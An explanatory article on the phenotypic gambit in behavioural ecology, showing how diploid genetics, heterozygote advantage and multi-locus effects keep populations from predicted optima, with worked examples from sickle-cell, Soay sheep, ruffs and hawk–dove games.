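# The phenotypic gambit and its genetic failures: how genetic architecture keeps populations off the optimum

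## What is the phenotypic gambit, and what does it assume?

The phenotypic gambit is a simplifying assumption in behavioural ecology, the study of how natural selection has shaped what animals do. Researchers work out which form of a trait would leave the most descendants and expect to find something close to it in nature, whatever genes underlie the trait. The biologist Alan Grafen named the assumption in 1984, and much of the research on foraging, mating, parental care and cooperation rests on it. It can fail, because the way a trait is inherited sometimes keeps a population away from the best form.

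Female great tits, common European songbirds, typically lay eight or nine eggs. Each extra egg is another possible descendant, but the parents can bring only so much food to the nest, so each chick in a larger brood gets less and is more likely to die. If, to use invented numbers, a chick in a brood of n survives with probability 0.85 − 0.05n, the pair can expect n × (0.85 − 0.05n) survivors. That gives 3.0 survivors from five eggs, 3.6 from eight or nine, 3.5 from ten and 3.0 from twelve, so eight or nine eggs is best. A biologist would use survival rates from real nests instead. West, Dall and colleagues, in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, list the great tit's clutch size among the traits that behavioural ecology can explain quantitatively, along with the 36 minutes for which a male dung fly copulates.

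That sum doesn't include genes, yet natural selection can change a population only if offspring inherit something from their parents. A locus is a place on a chromosome, and alleles are the alternative versions of the DNA found there. A haploid organism, such as a bacterium, carries one allele at each locus. A diploid organism, such as a bird or a human, carries two, one from each parent. A diploid individual with two copies of the same allele is a homozygote, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote. An individual's alleles make up its genotype, and its observable features, including its behaviour, make up its phenotype. The genotype–phenotype map is the rule that assigns a phenotype to each genotype. Genetic architecture is the detail behind that map: how many genes affect a trait, how strongly, how they interact, and which other traits they affect.

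Some differences between animals are not genetic. A tit may lay few eggs because it is hungry, for example. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* (Gini and Hager 2012) defines heritability as the proportion of the variation in a phenotype that genetic variation can explain. Field studies usually count only the additive genetic variance, the part that parents pass on predictably and on which selection can act. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* (Brommer and Kluen 2012) puts the heritability of three behaviours in blue tit chicks, including how much a chick struggles in the hand, at 16 to 29%. A trait with a heritability of zero would not respond to selection, however much it affected survival.

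In the simplest models, fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring. A graph of fitness against phenotype is called a fitness landscape, and for the great tit it peaks at clutches of eight and nine eggs. The best-known version, drawn by the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1932, instead plots a population's mean fitness against the frequencies of its alleles. Wright pictured selection driving the population up to the nearest peak. In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the two ideas should be kept separate. Behavioural ecologists predict that each individual will do the best it can in its circumstances, which can happen even in a population whose mean fitness is low.

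The best way to fight depends on how everyone else fights, whereas the best clutch size for one pair depends little on what its neighbours lay. In the hawk–dove game, two animals meet over a resource that provides two extra offspring. Hawks escalate until one suffers an injury that reduces its offspring by four; doves display and retreat if attacked. A hawk therefore averages −1 against another hawk and gains 2 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and averages 1 against another dove. If a fraction p of opponents play hawk, hawks average 2 − 3p and doves 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is one half. Playing hawk half the time is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), because once the population plays it, no rare alternative can invade. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept in 1973. Everyone averages 0.5 when the population plays this strategy. A population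 of doves would average 1, but the first hawk would gain 2 and its descendants would spread.

### Grafen's bet

Both calculations predict what will evolve directly from payoffs. Grafen set out the assumptions behind this step in a 1984 chapter on natural selection, kin selection and group selection. The gambit is to study selection on phenotypes, in Osinga and Marshall's words, "as if they were under simple genetic control at a single haploid locus", with a separate allele for each strategy. It also assumes that the payoffs in the model give the number of offspring each allele's bearers leave, and that mutation happens often enough to give every strategy a chance to invade.

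If all of this held, offspring would behave exactly as their parents do, so an allele whose bearers leave more offspring would make up a larger share of each new generation. With the invented figures above, an eight-egg allele leaves 3.6 survivors for every 3.0 from a twelve-egg allele, so the ratio of eight-egg to twelve-egg alleles grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. Starting from one bird in a thousand, the eight-egg allele would be in the majority after 38 generations. Mutation would keep introducing other strategies, and only a strategy that none of them could beat would last.

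Great tits are diploid, and more than one gene affects their clutch size. The phenotypic gambit is the bet that selection will still lead to the same clutch size as it would if the birds were haploid and a single gene set the trait. According to Springer, Crespi and Swanson (2011), in *Beyond the phenotypic gambit*, optimality models assume that the mechanism of inheritance is unimportant to the end point of selection. The models don't describe how fast a population gets there or by what route. Hammerstein (1996) defends leaving genetics out because such modellers ask only about evolution's "final stops".

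A chess player who opens with a gambit gives up a pawn in the hope of a better position. Behavioural ecologists give up genetic realism so that they can study traits whose genetics nobody has worked out, which Birch points out is still the vast majority of traits in the vast majority of species. West and colleagues describe this choice as deliberate and credit it with generalisations that apply from viruses to vertebrates. Grafen knew of exceptions, the standard one being the human sickle-cell allele, which protects against malaria in a single copy and causes severe anaemia in two. Thirty years later, when he had built a formal theory to connect population genetics with optimality, he admitted that its handling of such cases seemed to contain "an element of evasion".

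The chapter came out during a dispute over adaptation. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked what they called the adaptationist programme. They compared traits that arise as by-products to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that form wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. Artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that the spaces look designed for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an organism into separate traits, assume that selection has perfected each one, and explain any shortfall as a compromise with another trait. When one adaptive story fails, they said, biologists tell another and rarely consider chance, by-products of development or genes with several effects. Lewontin, a population geneticist, also objected that a population cannot reach an optimum without suitable heritable variation.

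Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, answered by pointing to adaptationists' past successes. Sceptics had asserted that it could not matter to a snail whether its shell had one band or two, but Arthur Cain, Philip Sheppard and their school went on to study the selection pressures that maintain the banding. This is a fair reply to the charge that adaptationists waste their time on trivial traits, but a weaker reply to Lewontin. Showing that a trait affects survival does not show that the population has reached the best available form of it, and a list of correct guesses does not show how many others were wrong. Grafen's formulation at least stated the genetic assumptions in dispute as conditions that a critic could check one at a time.

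### What the assumptions exclude

Haploidy excludes heterozygotes, which can produce offspring unlike themselves. Suppose that one diploid locus controlled clutch size, with one homozygote laying five eggs, the other twelve, and the heterozygote eight, and that eight was the optimal number. The eight-egg phenotype could never take over the population, because on average half the young of two eight-egg birds would be homozygotes that laid five or twelve. Haploidy also rules out meiotic drive, in which one of a diploid's two alleles gets into more than half of its eggs or sperm and spreads without benefiting the animal.

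The gambit also assumes a single locus with one allele for each strategy, which means that selection can favor any strategy without disturbing anything else. Real traits usually depend on many loci, and recombination reshuffles their alleles every generation, so a combination that served a parent well may never reach its young intact. In one-locus models with random mating, fixed fitness values and selection on survival alone, mean fitness rises until it reaches a peak. Birch describes a two-locus model, built by Patrick Moran in 1964, in which natural selection is the only force at work, yet mean fitness falls and the population comes to rest far from any peak.

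The number of loci can matter too. Gini and Hager describe a model in which a trait controlled by a small gene network adapts quickly but stops short of the optimum, while one controlled by a large network adapts more slowly but gets closer. Traits can also be linked genetically, either through pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, or through linkage disequilibrium, where alleles at different loci occur together more or less often than expected by chance. Either can tie clutch size to body size, for example, so that selection on one also changes the other. The gambit assumes that the trait under study has no such ties.

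When a modeller uses numbers of offspring as payoffs, the trait itself has to cause the difference in fitness. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* describes this as a substantive assumption that game theorists rarely mention because it is so deeply ingrained. Great tit pairs on rich territories, for example, may lay more eggs and also raise more chicks, so a naturalist who merely compared nests would overestimate the best clutch size. Randomly adding eggs to some nests and removing them from others solves that problem but does not reveal every cost. If an allele for larger clutches also shortened the mother's life, payoffs based only on this year's fledglings would leave out that cost, and the population could settle at a smaller clutch size than the model predicts.

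The last assumption is abundant mutation. It can fail because the allele for the best strategy does not exist in the population, or because that allele can be reached only through a series of mutations whose intermediate steps are harmful. Hellman and Edhan (2024), in *Game Changing Mutation*, model a haploid population that reproduces sexually and treat each locus as a player in a game, with its alleles as the available moves. Without mutation, the population always settles at a pure Nash equilibrium, a combination of alleles that no locus could improve by changing its own allele alone. This combination need not be the best one, and a new mutation changes the game by adding a move. A population can therefore miss the optimum even without the complications of diploid inheritance. *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability* makes the related point that in a landscape with many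 peaks, the peak a population climbs depends on where it started.

### A different claim under the same name

Much of the literature on animal personality uses "phenotypic gambit" for a different assumption, that the correlation between observed behaviours can stand in for the genetic correlation, the extent to which the behaviours share inherited influences. Researchers who find that bold individuals are also aggressive, for instance, want to know whether the two traits will evolve together. That depends on the genetic correlation, but estimating it takes measurements on large numbers of relatives, so many researchers use the observed correlation instead. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* notes that behavioural ecologists call this substitution the phenotypic gambit, while biologists more broadly know it as Cheverud's conjecture, after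 James Cheverud, who proposed it in 1988. It is better to keep "phenotypic gambit" for Grafen's assumption and "Cheverud's conjecture" for this one.

A formula that Brommer and Kluen use makes the risk in the conjecture plain. For two traits X and Y,

r_P = h_X h_Y r_G + √((1 − h_X²)(1 − h_Y²)) r_E

where r_P is the correlation between the phenotypes, r_G the genetic correlation, r_E the correlation that environmental influences produce, and h² the heritability of each trait. If both heritabilities are 0.25, the genetic correlation gets a weight of 0.25 and the environmental one a weight of 0.75. A genetic correlation of −0.4 and an environmental correlation of +0.4 then give an observed correlation of +0.2. The animals that are bolder are also more aggressive, perhaps because they ate well, although the genes push the two traits in opposite directions.

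Cheverud's conjecture and Grafen's gambit can each hold where the other fails, so they need different tests. Observed and genetic correlations may match perfectly in a population that heterozygote advantage keeps away from its optimum. In another population, every trait may be at its optimum while the observed correlations reflect only differences in how much food individuals found. Researchers test the conjecture by estimating both kinds of correlation in the same population and comparing them. They test the gambit by comparing the evolved phenotype with the one that an optimality or game model predicts, or by using a genetic model to show where selection would take the trait.

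| Assumption of the gambit | What can break it |
|---|---|
| Haploid inheritance: offspring copy the parent's strategy | Heterozygote advantage: the fittest individuals carry two different alleles and cannot breed true |
| One locus, with a separate allele for each strategy | Pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium: selection on one trait moves others with it |
| Payoffs give the number of offspring | Hidden trade-offs: the trait carries a cost that the observed correlations mask |
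| Enough mutation for every strategy to be tried | Missing variation, or sign epistasis: a mutation that helps on one genetic background does harm on another and blocks the path |

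## What if the best phenotype needs two different copies of a gene?

When heterozygotes are fittest, as in the invented example of the tits that lay eight eggs, the best phenotype can't take over a diploid population. We can use a one-locus model to calculate what share of the population ends up with that phenotype and how much fitness the population loses.

Take a locus with two alleles, A and a. Give heterozygotes (Aa) a fitness of 1, AA homozygotes 1 − s and aa homozygotes 1 − t, where s and t lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the frequency of A and q = 1 − p the frequency of a. If animals mate at random, the fertilised eggs are AA, Aa and aa in the proportions p², 2pq and q², and mean fitness is

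w̄ = 1 − sp² − tq²

An A allele shares its locus with another A with probability p, so the animals that carry it have an average fitness of 1 − sp. For a the figure is 1 − tq. Whichever allele has the higher average becomes more common, and the frequencies stop changing when sp = tq, which gives

p = t/(s + t)

This equilibrium is stable because if A becomes rarer, sp drops below tq and A spreads again. Putting the equilibrium frequencies into the formula for w̄ gives a mean fitness of 1 − st/(s + t). The shortfall, st/(s + t), is the segregation load, which is the fitness a population loses because heterozygotes keep producing less fit homozygous offspring.

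Suppose that AA animals are a tenth less fit than Aa animals, and aa animals four fifths less fit, so s = 0.1 and t = 0.8. Then A settles at a frequency of 0.89 and a at 0.11. About 79% of fertilised eggs are AA, 20% are Aa and 1% are aa. A behavioural ecologist who correctly worked out that the Aa phenotype was best would expect nearly every animal to have it, but only about one in five would. Mean fitness is 0.911, a load of about 0.089, which is only slightly better than the 0.9 of a population with no a allele.

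At most half of the fertilised eggs can be heterozygous, whatever the values of s and t, because 2p(1 − p) peaks at one half when p = 0.5. Reaching that maximum requires the two homozygotes to be equally unfit. If both kinds of homozygote always died before adulthood, every adult would be heterozygous, but half of each generation would be lost.

### Sickle cells and malaria

The sickle-cell allele, S, alters haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. People with two copies have sickle-cell disease, and in Africa 50 to 90% of them die before age five, according to *The epidemiology of sickle cell disease in children recruited in infancy*. People with one copy of S and one of the ordinary allele, A, have protection against malaria.

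Hedrick (2012), in *Resistance to malaria in humans*, estimates fitnesses from patient counts. In a Gambian study, 7 of 619 children with severe malaria were AS (carrying one normal and one sickle-cell copy of the gene), against 66 of 510 outpatients with milder illness. The odds of being AS were about 0.08 times as high among the severe cases. If malaria would otherwise kill a tenth of children, being AS improves survival by 0.1 × (1 − 0.08), or about 0.09. The tenth is an assumption, and Hedrick notes that another researcher suggested 0.07, which would reduce the advantage proportionally.

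He applied the same method to a sample from Burkina Faso, where a third allele, C, also protects against malaria:

| Genotype | Relative fitness (Hedrick) |
|---|---|
| AA | 0.86 |
| AS | 0.98 |
| SS | 0.11 |
| AC | 0.94 |
| SC | 0.50 |
| CC | 1.00 |

Ignoring C for now, the fitness of AA is about 12% lower than that of AS, and the fitness of SS is about 89% lower, so S should settle at a frequency of 0.12. At that frequency, 21% of newborns would be AS and 1.4% would be SS. This prediction is about right, since sickle-cell disease affects around 1% of births in many parts of Africa, according to the introduction to the Kenyan epidemiological study. The load, or the shortfall in average fitness relative to an AS person, is roughly 11%.

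The fitness estimates are less certain than the algebra. Kenyan death rates that Hedrick uses elsewhere in the same article give AA a fitness of 0.55 relative to AS, with SS at zero, and those values put the equilibrium frequency of S at 0.31. Protection also changes with age. *An Immune Basis for Malaria Protection by the Sickle Cell Trait* reports that AS cut clinical malaria by 20% in Kenyan children under two, by as much as 56% by the age of ten, and by 30% after that. A single fitness for each genotype averages over these ages, and over places with more and less malaria.

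### Horned sheep and ruffs

Soay sheep live wild on St Kilda, off the west coast of Scotland, where biologists have tracked individual animals since 1985. Rams fight over ewes, and those with big horns usually win, so biologists were puzzled that small-horned rams persisted. One gene largely determines horn type, and in 2013 Susan Johnston and colleagues compared the lives of rams with different versions of the gene.

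According to a news report carried by HuffPost, rams with two large-horn alleles sired about 3 lambs a year and had a 61% chance of surviving each year, while rams with two small-horn alleles sired 1.6 lambs a year and had a 75% chance. Heterozygotes also sired about 3 lambs a year, but they survived for four mating seasons on average, compared with three for the large-horn homozygotes. Multiplying these rounded averages gives a lifetime total of about 12 lambs for a heterozygous ram and 9 for one with two large-horn alleles. A ram with two small-horn alleles would sire about 6 if he also survived for four seasons.

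Grieshop, Ho and Kasimatis (2024) explain in *Dominance reversals* how two alleles that each carry a cost can produce a heterozygote that avoids most of both costs. In rams, the large-horn allele is dominant for breeding success and the small-horn allele is dominant for survival. If heterozygotes had been halfway between the homozygotes in both, they would have sired 2.3 lambs a year for 3.5 seasons, or about 8 lambs. Large-horn homozygotes sire 9, so the large-horn allele would have taken over. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Evolution and Genetics*, horn type doesn't affect a ewe's breeding success or lifespan, so the polymorphism depends entirely on selection in rams.

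Farm sheep provide a case involving fecundity, the same kind of trait as the great tit's clutch size. Gemmell and Slate (2006), in *Heterozygote Advantage for Fecundity*, describe five mutations in two genes that raise a ewe's litter size when she has one copy and impair the development of her eggs when she has two. They point out that the few accepted examples before theirs all involved resistance to disease. But their examples come from domesticated animals, so the Soay rams are better evidence about nature.

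The ruff is a wading bird whose males gather on shared display grounds to court females. Most males, 80 to 95% according to *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection*, are Independents, which grow dark ornamental plumage and defend small courts. Satellites have pale plumage and display alongside Independents. Faeders look like females. An inversion, a flipped stretch of chromosome, determines a male's type. *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion* reports that it is 4.5 million DNA letters long and contains at most 125 genes. Recombination rarely breaks up an inversion, so those genes are inherited as a block. Birds with two inverted copies die before hatching or soon after, so every Satellite and Faeder is a heterozygote.

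When two carriers of the inversion mate, a quarter of their young inherit two inverted copies and die. So even if Satellite were the best tactic for a male ruff, the population could never consist only of Satellites. In the captive flock studied in *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene*, Faeder females, which carry one inverted copy, laid fewer and smaller eggs than Independent females, and fewer of their chicks survived. The researchers infer that Faeder males make up for this by siring more young than the average male, but they did not measure it directly. The algebra with fixed s and t probably fits ruffs only loosely, since a mating tactic tends to become less successful as more males adopt it. Whether strategic games still reach their predicted outcome when some strategies exist only in heterozygotes is a separate question.

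### Why a second locus makes things worse

With one locus and constant fitnesses, selection still does what Sewall Wright supposed. The change in p over one generation works out as

Δp = (pq / 2w̄) × dw̄/dp

Since pq and w̄ are both positive, p always moves in the direction that raises mean fitness, and it stops at the peak of Wright's landscape. In the example with s = 0.1 and t = 0.8, mean fitness at the peak is 0.911, yet four animals in five lack the best phenotype.

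A second locus can remove even that guarantee. In an invented example, animals heterozygous at both of two loci have a fitness of 1, animals homozygous at both have 0.9, and animals heterozygous at only one have 0.6. The population starts with eggs and sperm that are half AB and half ab. Half of the offspring are AaBb and the rest are AABB or aabb, so mean fitness is 0.95. But the two loci are on different chromosomes, so half of the eggs and sperm that AaBb animals make are Ab or aB, which did not exist before. These produce animals heterozygous at only one locus. Mean fitness drops to 0.81 in the next generation and then settles at 0.775, where half of the animals are of the least fit type. A population made up entirely of AABB animals would have a mean fitness of 0.9.

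The fitnesses never changed, and neither mutation nor chance played a part. Selection favoured AB and ab in every generation, but recombination broke them up faster than selection could restore them. Moran's two-locus result comes from the same conflict. If the loci were so close together that recombination never separated them, AB and ab would act as two alleles of a single locus and mean fitness would stay at 0.95. Biologists credit inversions like the ruff's with holding good combinations together in this way, among other benefits.

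The sickle-cell gene has a milder interaction with the gene for α-globin, another part of haemoglobin. One α-globin variant, −α, also protects against malaria, but the protection disappears in people who have both AS and two copies of −α. The Kenyan fitnesses are 1 for AS with normal α-globin, 0.70 for AA with two copies of −α, and 0.55 for AS with two copies of −α, which is no better than having neither variant. Hedrick simulated the arrival of S, at a frequency of 0.01, in populations where −α was already common, and the outcome depended on how common it was. When −α began at 0.55, both variants persisted. When it began at 0.65, −α took over completely and S disappeared. Everyone in the second population ends up with a fitness of 0.70, and S cannot return because AS is worse than AA there.

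### Ways out

Heterozygote advantage favors any mutation that lets the best phenotype breed true. The C allele in the Burkina Faso table is one such mutation. CC people have the highest fitness, and two CC parents have only CC children. Hedrick calculates that C, starting at 1%, would take over a population of A alleles in a little more than 2,500 years. Where S is already at its equilibrium, this would take about 5,000 years, because people with one S and one C have a fitness of only 0.50. The load would then be gone. Hedrick puts the gain in mean fitness at about 11%, though the fitnesses in his table give closer to 14%.

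Gene duplication can also solve this problem. An error in recombination can place two different alleles side by side on one chromosome. An animal that inherits this chromosome from both parents has two copies of each allele and passes both alleles to all its offspring. Cherry (2026), in *Heterozygote advantage cannot explain MHC diversity*, tested how quickly this happens. The MHC genes make proteins that display fragments of invading microbes to the immune system, and they are the most variable genes in jawed vertebrates. A common explanation for this diversity is that heterozygotes display a wider range of fragments. Mattias Siljestam and Claus Rueffler published models in 2024 in which this advantage alone produced realistic diversity. Cherry added duplications to those models at a rate of one per billion eggs or sperm, with a population of 100,000.

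A chromosome with two MHC genes eventually took over in all 10,000 of Cherry's simulation runs, and the diversity collapsed. The median wait was about 139,000 generations. Diversity also collapsed when the second gene worked at only 2% of full strength. When Cherry instead allowed mutations that let a single MHC protein display more fragments, the broader version took over within 5,300 generations in every run.

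Displaying too many fragments may be harmful, since the immune system also has to avoid attacking the body's own cells. Cherry found that reducing fitness by 5% for displaying too many made little difference when diversity started low. Heterozygote advantage kept diversity high only when he made displaying too many lethal, and then in 81 of 100 runs that began with a narrow protein. He doubts that real species face such a lethal limit, because the number of MHC genes varies between species and even within them. He suggests that diversity may instead cause heterozygote advantage. If something else keeps MHC genes diverse, most animals will be heterozygotes, and selection will adapt the proteins to that state, leaving homozygotes worse off.

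A wait of 139,000 generations is short compared with the age of MHC genes, which are hundreds of millions of years old. In humans, at 25 years a generation, it is about 3.5 million years, far longer than the sickle-cell allele has existed. Hedrick gives an age of 1,440 years for the S allele in eastern Senegal, while *Genetic comparison of sickle cell anaemia cohorts* cites later estimates of about 7,300 and 22,000 years for the original mutation. Even 22,000 years is fewer than 900 generations. A larger population would produce duplications more often than Cherry's, but it is not surprising that duplication has not yet ended the sickle-cell load.

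Changes at other loci can end heterozygote advantage too. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Phenotypic Overdominance*, Van Dooren (2000) modelled a population in which body size depends on one main locus and several background loci. Heterozygotes at the main locus end up larger than both homozygotes only if selection pushes the population towards the largest body that the locus can produce. Mutations at the background loci keep moving that maximum, so the population is unlikely to keep up. Van Dooren concludes that such heterozygotes can arise but should be rare. His argument concerns heterozygotes with extreme phenotypes, so it applies less directly to Soay rams, whose advantage comes from combining two ordinary phenotypes.

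Genes that modify dominance can make it less likely that a gene duplication will spread and remove the load altogether. Grieshop and colleagues describe how a modifier that brings heterozygotes closer to the better homozygote in each respect reduces the load, and so weakens selection for the duplication.

### How often it happens

Diamantis Sellis and colleagues argued in 2011 that adaptation in diploids should regularly produce heterozygote advantage. A new mutation is rare, so nearly every copy is at first in a heterozygote, and whether it spreads depends on how well heterozygotes do. The invented survival figures for the great tit can illustrate this. Suppose each allele at one locus adds three eggs, so that every bird lays six and raises 3.3 young. A mutation that adds five eggs spreads because heterozygotes lay eight and raise 3.6 young. Birds with two copies lay ten, which is more than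 the optimum, and raise 3.5. The new allele therefore stops spreading at a frequency of 75%, when fewer than four birds in ten are heterozygotes and lay the best clutch.

An allele worth four eggs would then replace both, since two copies of it give eight. Sellis and colleagues also expected these balanced states to be short-lived, each giving way to another as a population adapts, so their argument is compatible with Cherry's and Van Dooren's. Heterozygote advantage can arise and disappear often, and a survey of any population at one moment would still find some loci in that state.

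Cherry cites a separate 2012 review by Hedrick, which concluded that most or all established cases of heterozygote advantage are of recent origin. The ruff is an exception. *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* dates its Faeder inversion to 3.8 million years ago and the Satellite version to about half a million. Grieshop and colleagues mention an inversion in rainbow trout that has probably persisted for 1.5 million years and affects males and females differently.

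Geneticists can also scan whole genomes for balancing selection, meaning any selection that keeps several alleles in a population. These scans flag less than 1% of the human genome, according to *Characterizing the detectable and invisible fractions of genomic loci under balancing selection*. That figure is hard to interpret because the classical methods detect only balanced polymorphisms that have lasted for a very long time, and would usually miss one as young as sickle cell. The same article cites a recent analysis that looked for a combined signal across many loci and suggests that hundreds of protein-changing variants shared among human populations are under recent balancing selection. The method cannot identify which variants they are. They also need not all involve heterozygote advantage, since *Temporal challenges in detecting balancing selection from population genomic data* includes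 selection that favours rare types, and selection that varies between places or over time, as balancing selection.

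## Do evolutionary games give the same answers once genetics is included?

The success of a ruff's mating tactic depends on how many other males use it, so the fitness of each genotype changes as the alleles spread. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by looking only for the stable endpoints of evolution, and *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, describes this as the basic approach. One way to check it is to work out the same game twice, once with offspring that copy their parent and once with two alleles and random mating.

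### Copying and random mating

The standard model of copying is called replicator dynamics. If xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, wᵢ the average number of offspring its players leave, and w̄ the population mean, the share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄

A strategy spreads while its fitness is above average. When the strategies' shares of the population stop changing, all the remaining strategies must have the same fitness.

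The diploid model tracks alleles instead. In the notation of the last section, the frequency of A after one generation of random mating is

p′ = (p²w_AA + pq w_Aa) / w̄

The second term has pq, half the share of heterozygotes, because they pass A to only half of their young. With constant fitnesses, this is the model that gave the segregation load. In a game, the fitnesses depend on p. The frequencies stop changing when the carriers of each allele do equally well on average:

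p w_AA + q w_Aa = p w_Aa + q w_aa

This rearranges to p(w_AA − w_Aa) = q(w_aa − w_Aa), so the two brackets must have the same sign. Wherever both alleles persist, heterozygotes are therefore fitter than both homozygotes, less fit than both, or equally fit. The population also meets the replicator condition only when all three genotypes are equally fit.

### Heterozygotes that mix their parents' strategies

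We treat the payoffs of the hawk–dove game from the first section as additions to a baseline number of offspring, which cancels out of the comparisons below. We assume that one homozygote always plays hawk, the other always plays dove, and heterozygotes play hawk a fixed fraction of the time.

Playing hawk does better than playing dove as long as opponents play hawk less than half the time. Animals with the hawk allele play hawk more often, on average, than animals with the dove allele, so the hawk allele spreads when hawk is played less than half the time and declines when it is played more. This brings the population to the ESS. If heterozygotes play hawk half the time, a quarter of the animals end up as pure hawks, a quarter as pure doves and half as mixers.

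A population can reach the ESS only if its available genotypes span it. If one homozygote played hawk 90% of the time, the other 60%, and heterozygotes something in between, the 60% type would take over and the population would remain more aggressive than the ESS.

Other games also give the same answer with or without genetics when heterozygotes mix the two strategies. In the Nash demand game, two animals each claim part of a resource and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Suppose the resource is six units, and one homozygote claims two while the other claims four. A claim of two always gets two. A claim of four gets four against a claim of two and nothing against another four, so it does better on average when fewer than half of all claims are for four. With or without genetics, the population settles where half of all claims are for four.

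In the prisoner's dilemma, each animal does better by defecting whatever its partner does, though two cooperators do better than two defectors. One repeated version includes only unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and heterozygotes that choose between cooperating and defecting at random for each partner. In this version, the defection allele takes over in both models.

An ESS made up of a single behaviour also resists invasion by new alleles if a homozygote plays it. A new allele is rare at first and appears almost entirely in heterozygotes. By the definition of an ESS, these heterozygotes do worse than the residents, provided the modeller tested the ESS against the behaviour they actually show.

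### Heterozygotes that play a third strategy

Heterozygotes don't have to average their parents' behaviour. In the Nash demand game, suppose they claim three units, exactly half the total. Under replicator dynamics, a population in which everyone claims half is stable. A diploid population can't stay in that state, because on average half the young of two fair parents are modest or greedy. It settles at 39.7% modest, 46.6% fair and 13.7% greedy animals. Fair animals do best, averaging 2.6 units against 2.0 for modest and 1.6 for greedy animals, but the population mean is only 2.2, compared with 3 if everyone were fair.

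The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem when heterozygotes play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds and cooperating costs the actor 1 and gives the partner 3. Under replicator dynamics, universal defection is stable, but so is a fully cooperative population if more than 37% of its members play tit-for-tat. In the diploid model, universal defection is still stable, but the cooperative outcome contains 51% unconditional cooperators, 41% tit-for-tat players and 8% defectors. Selection can't remove the defectors because a quarter of the offspring of two tit-for-tat parents are defectors.

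Both of these heterozygotes use fairly sophisticated strategies. A simpler possibility in the hawk–dove game is a "goose", whose aggression is halfway between a hawk's and a dove's. Hawks take the resource from geese and geese take it from doves. When two geese meet, they might fight less violently than hawks, at a cost that cancels the value of the resource, or signal aggression and then share peacefully. The payoffs to the animal in the left-hand column are:

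| | Against a hawk | Against a goose | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Goose | 0 | 0 if geese fight, 1 if they share | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Geese never do worse than doves and do better against doves, so doves disappear under replicator dynamics. Hawks, now a share x of the population, then earn 2 − 3x. If geese fight each other, they earn 0, and the population settles at two thirds hawks and one third geese. If geese share, they earn 1 − x, and the population settles at half hawks and half geese.

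In the diploid model, doves can't disappear while there are geese, because geese produce them. Let p be the frequency of the hawk allele. If geese fight, hawks earn 2 − 3p², geese 2q² and doves q². The condition that both alleles do equally well becomes

p(2 − 3p² − 2q²) + q³ = 0

If geese fight, the solution is p ≈ 0.80, which gives 64.4% hawks, 31.7% geese and 3.9% doves. If geese share, they earn 2q, and the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.74, with 54.6% hawks, 38.6% geese and 6.8% doves. Including genetics therefore changes each type's proportion by less than four percentage points if geese fight, but reduces the proportion of geese by more than eleven percentage points if they share.

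Geese are the fittest type in both diploid outcomes, but a heterozygote can change the result without being the fittest type. This happens when the goose is replaced by a "retaliator", which shares with doves and other retaliators but fights back against hawks. Under replicator dynamics, a stable population is either half hawks and half doves or entirely peaceful, with retaliators making up more than a third and doves the rest. In the diploid model, the only stable outcome is 2.8% hawks, 27.8% retaliators and 69.4% doves.

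Retaliators are the least fit type there, with a fitness of 0.94 against 0.97 for doves and 1.08 for hawks. One in six hawk alleles is in a hawk and the rest are in retaliators, so the hawk allele's average fitness is 0.97. One in six dove alleles is in a retaliator and the rest are in doves, so the dove allele's average fitness is also 0.97.

With constant fitnesses, this balance would be unstable and one of the alleles would take over. It is stable here because payoffs change with the mix of types. If the hawk allele becomes rarer, retaliators meet fewer hawks and lose less, while hawks meet more doves, so the allele recovers. Heterozygotes are opponents as well as parents, so their frequency affects the other types' payoffs. The mean payoff in this population is nearly twice the 0.5 that animals average at the hawk–dove ESS, so a population that misses the ESS is not necessarily worse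 off.

We can apply the same condition to ruffs if we assume, for simplicity, that one inversion affects both sexes alike and kills every homozygote. The inversion loses copies whenever two carriers mate, so it can persist only if carriers produce more fertilised eggs on average than other birds, whereas a game theorist would expect Satellites and Independents to have equal success. Carriers must produce about 6% more if they make up a tenth of adults, and about 14% more if they make up a fifth.

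Hammerstein replies that states like these are temporary, because new mutations keep arising until one removes the genetic obstacle, for example by producing an allele whose carriers are all geese. This argument depends on mutation being able to produce such an allele, and it doesn't show which outcome a population reaches when several are stable.

### When several outcomes are stable

Even without sex or heterozygotes, the number of loci can determine which stable outcome a population reaches. *Adaptive Topographies and Equilibrium Selection in an Evolutionary Game* (Osinga and Marshall, 2015) analyzes a game between relatives in different roles, such as parent and offspring. Cooperating lowers an animal's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, and if both cooperate, each gets an extra d. An animal may cooperate in both roles, in either one alone, or in neither, which makes four complete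 strategies. In one model, each complete strategy is an allele at a single locus, as the gambit assumes. In the other, each role has its own locus, and selection acts on the two loci independently.

If f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of the cooperative alleles at the two loci and r is the relatedness between the players, then in the two-locus model

rate of change of f₁ = f₁(1 − f₁)[rb − c + (1 + r)d f₂]

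The equation for f₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. With b = 2, c = 0.5, d = 0.25 and r = 0.185, cooperation in one role spreads only if more than 44% of animals cooperate in the other role. Universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable, as they are in the single-locus model.

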